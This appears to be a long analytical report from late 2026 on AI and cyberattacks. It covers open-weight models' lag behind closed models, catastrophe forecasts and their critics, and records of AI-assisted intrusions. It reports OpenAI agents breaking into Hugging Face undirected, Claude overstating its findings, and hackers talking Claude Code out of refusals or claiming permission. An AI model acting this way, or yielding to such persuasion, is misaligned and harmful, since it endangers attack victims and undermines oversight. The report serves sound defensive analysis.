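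On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of the delay, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, had reached the level of the best closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4, released in March with 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. Mythos Preview scored 165, and by October the best closed models had reached 171.

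Suppose, then, that a closed model first shows some new ability at the beginning of December 2026. Six months later is the beginning of June 2027 and seven months later is the beginning of July. If the delay holds, anyone will be able to download that ability by about July 2027, which is right in the middle of the insiders' window. (Curi does not report that they worked it out this way.)

The date could easily be earlier. Epoch counted back from October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. Counting between releases, from March or April to August, gives a delay of only four or five months. In July, AISI, which counts between releases, estimated a delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. With that delay, the December ability would be available between April and July 2027.

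| Who measured | What they compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests, release to release | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Length of hacking task | About 5.7 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, counted back from October | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at other tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put their general delay at 93 days on 3 December.

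A delay measured in the past may not hold for the next ability. AISI said in July that its figures could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps of April, and those models have since come close to doing so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's June model. The delay was five months, and the comparison was a fair test of the prediction because the harder networks were new. Epoch's own figure is less reliable than it looks, since some of the scores behind it come from only a few tests.

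Downloading a model is also easier than using it well. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-weight models take technical expertise and a lot of computing power. July 2027 is therefore a reasonable date for organised groups with some money. Amateurs would probably need longer or have to rent the ability from someone else.

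### Slow repairs and shared systems

Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser some time before users receive the update, so attackers can use the code to work out the flaw while users are still exposed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this public code and up to 48 hours. The model built a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

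Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000, so the $1,000 figure is a little misleading as the price of a first attack. The most recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about as much. Still, Firefox is a well-run project that now ships updates every week, and a freely available model was faster than that.

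Hospitals and waterworks are presumably much slower to secure their systems. The signatories of the August letter listed old bugs, unpatched software and ageing systems, and acknowledged that some machines cannot be patched without interrupting an essential service. More money may not solve this quickly. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) described security chiefs at major companies who had bigger budgets but were too overwhelmed to act. This evidence makes the premise believable, but the argument depends on how many months a typical waterworks needs, which the evidence doesn't establish.

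Damage from a cyberattack can spread through shared software. Firefox alone has about 200 million users. In October 2026, a run of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind many websites, and people began to speak of "Black October". Damage can also spread through shared services. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* points out that telecommunications, finance, health care and transport all rely heavily on electricity, so a long blackout would stop much else. But that electricity comes from more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids in the continental United States, and a hacker who got into one plant would not automatically have access to the rest.

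### From more attacks to a catastrophe

Attackers have already reached infrastructure. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and caused a four-day shutdown. An attack on American water systems involved a script that AI had apparently written, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Both attacks are alarming but far smaller than the event in the companies' scenarios.

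The best argument for the last step is that many more groups might become able to attempt an attack on a national scale. In the past few could, and most of those worked for governments that feared retaliation. If thousands of groups can attempt one, it matters less that nearly all of them would prefer a ransom. If 1,000 capable groups each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 1%. These figures are invented and nobody has real ones, so the same reasoning can support either alarm or calm. The break-in at Hugging Face somewhat strengthens the case for alarm, because it happened without any person wanting it.

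Earlier forecasts are not much help either. In Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025), the security investor Phil Venables said "It's definitely going to come" and wondered whether it would take three, six or twelve months. Twelve months later, AI-assisted attacks have come, but an outage of the kind the insiders describe has not. In early autumn, Lambert thought events were disproving the gravest warnings about open-weight models. After Black October, he wrote that he still largely held that view but was "nervous about it".

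### Who gains from the warning

Many of the people giving the warning would profit if others acted on it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode*, the August letter urges everyone to adopt AI-powered defences, and its signatories include AI developers and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Developers of closed models also compete with open-weight models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded directly to that model's launch by warning about open-weight models with strong hacking skills. The planners of the "day after" exercises also have a political interest, since they hope to influence future laws. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026), a critic of such disaster stories, compares the exercises to marketing aimed at Congress.

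The AI companies could be right despite their interests. Mastercard, Visa and Citigroup also signed the letter, and they are more likely to be victims of an attack than to sell protection against one. The AI companies would be the targets of the public revolt they are planning for. The finding that open-weight models follow within months doesn't depend on the companies' word, because AISI and Epoch measured it separately. The companies' interests matter more for the claim that a catastrophe will come within a year, which rests on the judgement of unnamed people in the industry.

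## The case that AI mainly speeds up ordinary attacks

Many security specialists accept that AI models are getting better at hacking but do not expect a catastrophe. Some point out that criminals mostly use AI to do what they did before. Others cite more than thirty years of predicted cyber catastrophes that never came.

### Familiar methods, less time

Jiwon Lim argues in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI mainly makes existing hacking methods faster and cheaper. Hackers were studying their targets, sending deceptive emails and stealing passwords long before they had chatbots. Lim wrote after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and called the fears it raised "understandable, but misplaced". North Korean hackers have used language models to research published vulnerabilities, and leaked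 chats from the ransomware gang Black Basta show members discussing ChatGPT as a way to write phishing emails.

In 2025 and 2026, one hacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The tools surveyed hundreds of servers and sped up work on the exploits. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the hacker had persuaded it to help and begun the live attack. The hacker achieved far more than one person could have alone, but still directed every stage. Lim considers this case more typical than the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did most of the work.

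Criminals may also have little reason to have AI carry out entire attacks. In Computer Weekly's *ESET*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET said that basic scans of the internet keep finding badly secured remote-access systems. A gang that can already find more easy victims than it can handle gains little from AI that hacks autonomously.

Lim therefore wants organisations to spend money on installing patches quickly, checking identities (for example, by asking for a code from an employee's phone as well as a password) and adding layers of defence. Layers are useful partly because many of Mythos Preview's most damaging exploits combined several flaws, and defenders can stop such an attack by blocking any one of them. If Calder Freight kept its booking server on a separate part of the network, an intruder in the mailbox would still need another way into the server. These measures help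 against both people and AI agents, so Calder would not have wasted its money if Lim is wrong about the future.

### What the figures measure

Lim's numbers come mostly from companies that sell security products, so they deserve some of the same suspicion as the AI companies' warnings. CrowdStrike reported 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. But if a gang that carries out 50 attacks a year started using ChatGPT in January 2025 and otherwise carried on as before, the count of attacks by AI users would rise by 50 with no additional victims. The figure is decent evidence that hackers are adopting AI, but it doesn't measure how many attacks happened because of AI. Lim also notes that most of these attacks used existing methods.

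Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. Break-ins could rise by much less than that, because an attacker may need only one person at a company to click. If each of Calder's forty employees has an independent 2% chance of clicking on a clumsy email, the chance that at least one will click is about 55%. Raising each person's chance to 9% raises the overall chance to about 98%, which is less than double, and a click is only the start of a break-in. A fraudster who wants as many separate victims as possible gains much more.

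The remaining figure is that 82% of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software. Lim does not name a source for it, but adds that Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. Both numbers support spending on identity checks, because an intruder who logs in with a real password looks like an employee. Neither measures the effect of AI, because neither compares hackers who use it with hackers who don't. They also don't show that software flaws are unimportant, because an intruder can get in through a flaw and then use programs already on the computer.

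AI may not be what first made attacks faster. flyingpenguin's security blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* discusses data in which breakout times, the time intruders take to move beyond the first computer, were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The blogger objects that programmers could use AI coding tools from mid-2021, so the "pre-AI" period should end earlier. But the tools of 2021 could do little more than suggest code, and something else was probably helping the intruders too.

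### Who gains most

Lim follows CrowdStrike in expecting moderately skilled groups to gain most from AI. One example is the criminal group Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations. Its members know enough to check a model's work but previously lacked the resources to operate as quickly and widely as AI allows. In this view, elite spies gain less because they could already do most of what AI offers. The Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into a malicious program called LAMEHUG, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement. Beginners can buy a criminal AI tool for as little as $300, but they often fail to notice its mistakes.

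Researchers at Cisco's security group Talos have since found better evidence in logs of what hackers typed into AI models, which were left on the hackers' computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that novices produced malicious programs but struggled to improve them, as Lim would expect, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". The logs come only from people who carelessly left them behind, but they make it harder to believe that AI makes only minor improvements to experts' work. The most skilled hackers may get the best tools out of AI while moderately skilled groups account for most of the extra victims. Lim's claim would then be right about the number of attacks but wrong about the most dangerous ones.

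### Thirty years of Pearl Harbors

Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, objects to the forecasts themselves. Responding to the AI companies' "day after" exercises, Lawson wrote that cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the disaster, or fear of it, will make Washington act. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence that the danger is real.

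The comparison with Pearl Harbor dates from 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress that government and business had protected their computers poorly, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hazard, Outrage and Panetta's Cyber Speech*. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler said terrorists or rogue states would not need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down the banking system from Libya, Tehran or Pyongyang. He quoted a former intelligence official who offered to "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. In RAND's 1996 exercise, *The Day After ... in Cyberspace II*, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

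By 2010 the stories had become more violent. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) describes a scenario by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake in which an attack wrecks or disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands. Clarke used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor", and The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* reports that Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned in October 2012 of an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life". In 2026 Panetta was still warning of blackouts.

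Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the comparison from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* and found that its meaning hardly changed. Government officials did most to spread it, often without evidence or clarity about who would attack, and the press repeated their claims uncritically. After Russia used cyberattacks to interfere in the 2016 presidential election, many critics concluded that the talk of wrecked infrastructure had focused Americans on the wrong threat. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Middleton called such scenarios a "dangerous distraction", although they agreed that infrastructure needed better protection.

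Lawson's script fits the AI executives fairly well. Curi reports that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, although OpenAI denies treating its own scenarios as inevitable. The part about public panic fits less well, because the executives are preparing for people to turn against the AI industry, which would be a political reaction and possibly a sensible one.

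Skeptics have a stronger case against a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The costliest cyberattack so far was probably NotPetya, at $10 billion, according to John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the warning was not credible because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would last or how it would escape the police, as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*.

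Attackers who use AI agents also face a practical obstacle, because the agents need a model and a great deal of computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once the machines have been hijacked. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this requirement "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". But Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. He may be right even if nobody can take over the entire internet.

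### What people do when the power fails

Lawson uses "cyber-doom scenario" to mean an imagined cyberattack that destroys infrastructure and then brings down the economy or society. In his older work *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, he assumes for the sake of argument that hackers could cause mass disruption, and asks whether such a collapse would follow.

He finds similar predictions in the 1920s, when air-power theorists expected bombing to paralyse industrial countries. Bombing killed huge numbers of people in the Second World War, but Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation. In August 2003 a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, and one report attributed as many as eleven deaths to it. A sociologist in New York saw no panic or rise in crime, and local people were directing traffic at most junctions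 within minutes. Volunteers largely organised the evacuation of nearly half a million people from Lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people panic in a crisis, but weaker evidence about how much a long attack would hurt them, since calm neighbours cannot keep a hospital running indefinitely. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation that works for the American government, points out that attackers, unlike natural disasters, can keep going for weeks or months and set off new crises. The wartime bombers also attacked repeatedly, which supports Lawson's argument, but a bombed country knows it is at war and has organised for it.

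The failed forecasts are similarly limited as evidence, since they justify distrust of the people who made them but give little reason to think a catastrophe is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It adds one to the number of past events and divides by the number of years plus two. With no catastrophe in the 35 years since 1991, that gives 1/37, or about 3%, for the next year, and the same method gives about 22% for the next ten years. Taken at face value, even the sceptics' own record leaves a considerable risk over a decade, though it doesn't support a confident forecast for 2027.

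The rule also depends on the future resembling the past, which the AI companies deny. Schwartau and Toffler were writing when few people could carry out a sophisticated attack. Hackers have also caused physical damage. The Cato Institute notes that Stuxnet, probably an American and Israeli attack, destroyed as much as 10% of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium by making centrifuges spin at erratic speeds. That attack took governments to carry out, so the question is whether AI will enable others to do the same.

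### What the second half of 2026 changed

Lim's claim that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" has held up least well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them to, and in September researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of spies and criminals using swarms of agents to automate attacks, according to Sabin. People still chose the targets in those cases but no longer did every step themselves.

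Lim was also reassured that only selected companies could use Mythos Preview. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that roughly matched its successor, Mythos 5, in AISI's tests. Before these tests, the security technologist Bruce Schneier had told Transformer that the results of simply asking an AI to break into a network "aren't great", though he correctly expected them to improve.

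Another weakness is Lim's description of faster attacks as "a change in timelines, not in type". Suppose Calder installs each security update ten days after its release. If attackers used to take forty days to build an exploit from the update and now take twenty, Calder is still safe from that exploit. If they take twelve hours, as GLM-5.3 did in its fastest attack on Firefox, Calder is exposed for nine and a half days after every serious update. Faster attacks can make no difference for years, then matter a great deal once attackers build exploits before defenders install the patches.

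Most of the rest of this case is still sound. Criminals still rely on familiar methods, and beginners still struggle to carry out attacks. Identity checks and layers of defence look at least as useful as before, because even a very capable model needs several steps to do serious damage. Patching remains good advice, but organisations will find it harder to patch fast enough.

On 11 October, hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI agents may have helped, and the Associated Press used the attack to discuss future AI attacks while saying that AI's role was unclear. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, objects to both and cites experts who told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. If those experts are right, the attack supports Lim's priorities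 and shows that hackers can still reach part of a country's food supply without AI.

### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper and that organisations should patch sooner. They disagree about how much of an attack AI performs. If a skilled person must direct each intrusion, the number of such people limits the number of intrusions, but that limit largely disappears if agents can run whole attacks. The disagreement will be hard for investigators to settle, because AI-written code and emails can erase the personal habits that help them identify attackers.

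The two sides also disagree about whether success in tests carries over to real targets. Those who expect a catastrophe think the tests show what criminals will soon be able to do. Lim sees a large gap between a laboratory and a criminal's operation. The Hugging Face break-in offers some support for both views, since the victim was a real company but OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test.

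Some sceptics are optimistic about securing AI systems. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at America's cybersecurity agency, told Johnson that companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though this would make the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Martin (2026), in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!*, mocks the AI companies for only now making offline testing standard, when malware researchers were already doing it by about 2011. These measures address accidents in a company's own laboratory but do less to prevent deliberate misuse. Biasini found that hackers usually got past a model's safeguards just by telling it that they had permission, and one who was refused switched to an uncensored model. The measures also don't resolve the NCSC's doubt that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

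Finally, Lim, MITRE and Lawson differ on what governments should prepare for. Lim wants them to strengthen everyday defences and avoid basing policy on speculative worst cases. MITRE wants emergency planning to include elements of civil defence, in case a hostile state attacks infrastructure for months. Lawson criticises doom scenarios, but like MITRE he thinks governments should prepare for a large attack. He wants them to make infrastructure more resilient and less centralised and to help local people organise themselves, and he fears that officials who expect panic will put the military in charge instead.

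## How much of recorded attacks AI carries out

The number of attacks AI can add depends largely on how much of each attack a person still has to do, and records of real attacks suggest that the person's part is shrinking. AI carried out part of the break-in in about one in six documented AI-related attacks in 2025 and nearly half in 2026. No record covers AI's role in cyberattacks as a whole, because victims often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI.

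The three main records draw on different evidence. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website, collects published reports of attacks. The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues looks at what banned users had asked Claude to do. A series of reports by Google's threat analysts, including Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), describes what the analysts have seen hackers do with AI.

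| Record | Source of the evidence | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Reports by AI developers, security companies, governments and the press | January 2023 to 17 November 2026 | 289 attacks |
| Guru and colleagues | Claude accounts that Anthropic banned | March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Break-ins that Google investigated, misuse of its Gemini models and its own research | November 2025 to November 2026 | Individual cases |

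### Published attacks

Each entry in *AI Hacking Incidents* is one operation whose attackers are said or credibly suspected to have used AI. The compilers warn that they will have missed some attacks and got others wrong.

| Year | Attacks listed | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

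At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201 attacks, two and a half times as many as 2025. The number in which AI did attack work has already risen sixfold, from 13 to 79. The site also sorts all 289 attacks by how much AI did. It classes 25 as run by AI alone, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as AI assisting a human. The first two groups total 92, as do the 13 and the 79, so "attack work" evidently means anything beyond assistance. A person still shared the work in nearly three-quarters of those 92 attacks.

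The 45% is a share of attacks known or thought to involve AI, not of all cyberattacks. The list leaves out, for example, a break-in by a gang that used a stolen password and no AI.

The compilers grade every entry by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. They rate 146 attacks, about half, as "confirmed", which means that the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator had solid evidence, such as a record of the hacker's prompts. Another 110 are "strong", because a credible security company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of comments in the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", often on thin or second-hand evidence. Even in a confirmed case, investigators may not know which steps the AI took.

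Changes in what people report could explain part of the rise from 16% to 45%. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that five government-linked hacking groups had used ChatGPT, mostly for research and small programming jobs, and the site has an entry for each group. A hacker asking a chatbot for help with a script is no longer newsworthy, and if security companies and journalists stopped reporting such cases but kept reporting autonomous ones, the autonomous share would rise even if hackers' behavior had not changed.

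For that explanation to hold, people must have ignored about 309 assisted attacks in 2026 that they would have reported a year earlier. If the share had stayed at 16%, the 79 attacks in which AI did attack work would have been part of a total of about 486. That many missing cases is quite possible, given how ordinary AI has become, but it can't explain why the number of attacks in which AI did attack work rose from 13 to 79. Investigators looking harder for AI might account for some of that increase, but probably not all of it.

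The zeros for 2023 and 2024 also partly reflect which crimes reporters found interesting at the time. All five entries for 2023, and ten of the 27 for 2024, concern faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping in which criminals cloned a voice. These frauds often involve no break-in, which leaves little attack work for an AI to do.

Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks, or 20%. A single publisher reported another 201, and the compilers know of the other 31 only through a database of incidents. A single publisher may well be right, and is sometimes the only organisation that holds the logs, but no outsider can check how it decided that an AI was acting alone. At least 35 of the 92 attacks in which AI did attack work depend on one publisher or a database entry, because only 57 attacks in the whole set have more support than that.

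### What banned users asked Claude to do

Anthropic could see what its own users were doing without waiting for published reports. Guru and colleagues summarized the activity of each of the 832 accounts and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods that gives security companies a shared set of terms. ATT&CK sorts methods into 14 "tactics", which are an intruder's aims, such as lateral movement, and lists specific techniques under each. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques.

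Of the users studied, 574 (69%) had Claude help them build attack tools of some kind, including 560 who developed malicious software. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to get round or switch off security software. Fewer, 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which made up only 0.7% of all the recorded actions.

The researchers needed accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, so their sample probably favours people who used Claude heavily. Four-fifths of the 832 users had misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them. The sample could therefore look more advanced than hackers in general.

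The selection could also make the 6.5% too low for hackers as a whole, rather than too high. If Anthropic bans someone who is still writing malicious software, it will never see that person try to move through a victim's network. Hackers can also switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight one, for the later stages. The data end in March 2026, before criminals rushed to adopt ready-made agent tools that autumn.

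Claims about growing danger rest mostly on the study's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Up to 35 points are for threat, meaning how clear the user's bad intentions are, how skilled they seem and how hard they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and use of tools.
- Up to 35 points are for what the study calls vulnerability, meaning how much the model could contribute to the harm. Connections that let a program automate its actions earn more.
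- Up to 30 points are for impact, whether actual or potential.

Anthropic's method adds the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies them, because an attack that lacks any one ingredient should fail. For example, a user who has a new malicious program, but shows no sign of having used it on anyone, might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Their total is 50 under Anthropic's method but would be zero under the usual formula. In a technical note, Guru and colleagues explain that they wanted to catch such users early, and accept that their scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

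The rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher shows that Anthropic found the accounts of the second half-year more worrying, but not that they had more victims.

The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If hackers had behaved the same way all year and Anthropic had caught 200 low-risk accounts in each half, it would have had to catch 100 higher-risk accounts in the first half and about 255 in the second to produce the reported shares. Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk users in six months, without getting any better at finding the others. It was building new detectors for those higher-risk users, so it might have managed part of that improvement.

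Counts that don't depend on the risk score suggest a real but modest change, with some hackers moving from preparation to live operations. In the second half-year, the researchers saw an 8.9% rise in searches for user accounts on computers that intruders had already entered, and a 6.2% rise in automated copying of data. Tool-building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are much smaller than the jump in the score, so the headline figure probably exaggerates the shift.

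Asking for help with lateral movement was the best single marker of a dangerous account. The 54 users who did so scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all users. Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted much about the rest of a user's score. A hacker who hands live operations to an AI therefore need not be an expert, which bears on the earlier argument about who gains from AI.

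### A year of Google's reports

Google investigates break-ins through its security company, Mandiant, so it sees what intruders leave on victims' computers as well as what they type into a chatbot. In November 2025 its analysts reported that hackers, who had already been using AI to save time, had begun within the past year to deploy malicious programs that used AI during an attack and could change their behaviour while running.

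The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covered the last three months of 2025. It described hackers using AI to study targets, deceive people and write malicious software more productively. The new kind of program existed, but most of what Google saw was familiar work done faster, much as Lim argued that spring.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post from a member of the team, says the analysts had for the first time found a criminal with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page, and it affected the tool's two-factor authentication, which asks for a code as well as a password.

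Google inferred AI's role from the code, with what it called "high confidence", and had not seen anyone ask an AI for the exploit. SC Media reports that the program included a made-up severity score for the flaw, explanatory notes like those in a programming textbook, and a tidy layout typical of AI-written code. A criminal has no obvious reason to add a severity score to a private exploit, and an invented score is the sort of thing a language model produces. These clues are good evidence that AI helped to write the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program. Tech.co's *Google Reports a First* nevertheless said in its headline that hackers had used AI to identify a security flaw.

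The criminal planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and thought Google's discovery of it "may have prevented its use". The company did not believe the criminal had used its Gemini model.

By September the reports were mainly about agents. CyberInsider describes one criminal who took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and keys, using a team of AI agents. Between April and June, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud computers and combined an AI coding chatbot with prewritten instructions. SecurityWeek adds that a Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate both break-ins and what follows them.

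Google made its strongest claim on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. The system, which they call "exploit_agent", watches widely used software for security fixes, compares the code before and after each fix to find the flaw, then drafts an exploit and runs it against targets. Several AI agents share the work, and some use models that the hackers host themselves. Data on one of the hackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

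Here criminals used the procedure that the Epoch researchers tried on Firefox, which is serious evidence that agents can remove the need for a skilled operator. But "without a human in the loop" describes only the intrusion itself. People had built the system and written its Russian-language comments, one of which told the user where to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation". Presumably people also decided what to do with the results. Once such a system is running, though, its owners can attack another website with almost no human work.

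A paper summarised by the SANS Institute calls the July break-in at Hugging Face the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack, because the agents kept going for about four days with nobody directing or supervising them. Google's case came later, but somebody intended it, so it counts as the first only if an attack has to be intended.

Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that hackers were exploiting in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping people find flaws. But the count includes flaws people found without AI, August was a single month, and defenders with better tools may be noticing attacks they used to miss.

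Google's reports are most useful for showing that a method is in use, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because each edition concentrates on what is new. Someone who read only these reports would probably conclude that the typical hacker in late 2026 was running a team of agents. Google also sells security services, which its findings make more attractive, though it was fairly careful to distinguish what it believed from what it knew.

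### GTG-1002 and the last decision

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. AI automated 80–90% of the tactical work, according to a summary of press coverage in the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025).

Guru and colleagues describe in more detail how the hackers and Claude divided the work. The hackers connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing programs so it could run them directly. Claude surveyed the targets' internet-facing systems and broke in through a flaw in a public web server. Once inside, it collected keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud computers, deciding what to examine next without waiting for instructions. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records for removal.

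The humans set the strategy and built the system around the model. They also directed the final step, which was downloading the stolen data to their own machine. Guru and colleagues infer that the operator wanted to keep control of the most important decisions.

That makes the "80–90%" figure easy to misread. If an agent runs 900 scans and a person chooses the victim and orders the theft, the AI has done more than 99% of the steps, but the person has made both of the decisions that made them a crime. The percentage is useful for estimating how many more attacks one team could run, but it is a poor measure of who was in charge.

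GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how it linked the steps together. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack and changes its plan along the way, so a count of techniques would have missed the most important feature of the case.

Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's original account. They complained that it left out the technical traces other organisations would need to check their own networks for the same intruders, and some suspected the company of advertising its product's power. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes produced login details that did not work. The hackers therefore had to check its results, and a figure for automated steps can easily leave out that skilled work.

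The later study describes the steps in more detail, which answers some of these doubts, but the evidence still comes from Anthropic. The company's claim is easier to believe than it was in 2025, mainly because Google and Microsoft have since described comparable methods in attacks that Anthropic did not help investigate.

### One hacker and nine Mexican agencies

The hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies personally did a larger share of the work and, in Lim's account, directed every stage. Gambit Security, the company that exposed the break-ins, recovered the hacker's conversations with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Such conversations are good evidence because they show who proposed each step, which investigators can rarely tell from the damage on a victim's computer.

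Lim uses the case to argue that AI still needs a human operator. The case supports that, but it also shows that AI can greatly reduce the need for skilled people without eliminating it. Breaking into nine government agencies would once have taken a team months. If AI lets each capable hacker do the work of five, intrusions can grow fivefold with no new hackers and no fully autonomous attacks, though the number of hackers still limits the total.

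### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft published Maniath and Jasmin's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026), which describes a break-in at an unnamed internet service provider. The intruders entered through a web application on one of the provider's servers and found what they needed to open its database. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the intruders were reading subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had planted small programs on three more servers, which let them control those machines from outside.

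When servers could not connect to the intruders' computers, the operation found one that could and sent the others' traffic through it. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that everything it observed, until defenders contained the attack, took a few hours. Much of the work overlapped, with data theft on one server taking place during preparations on another.

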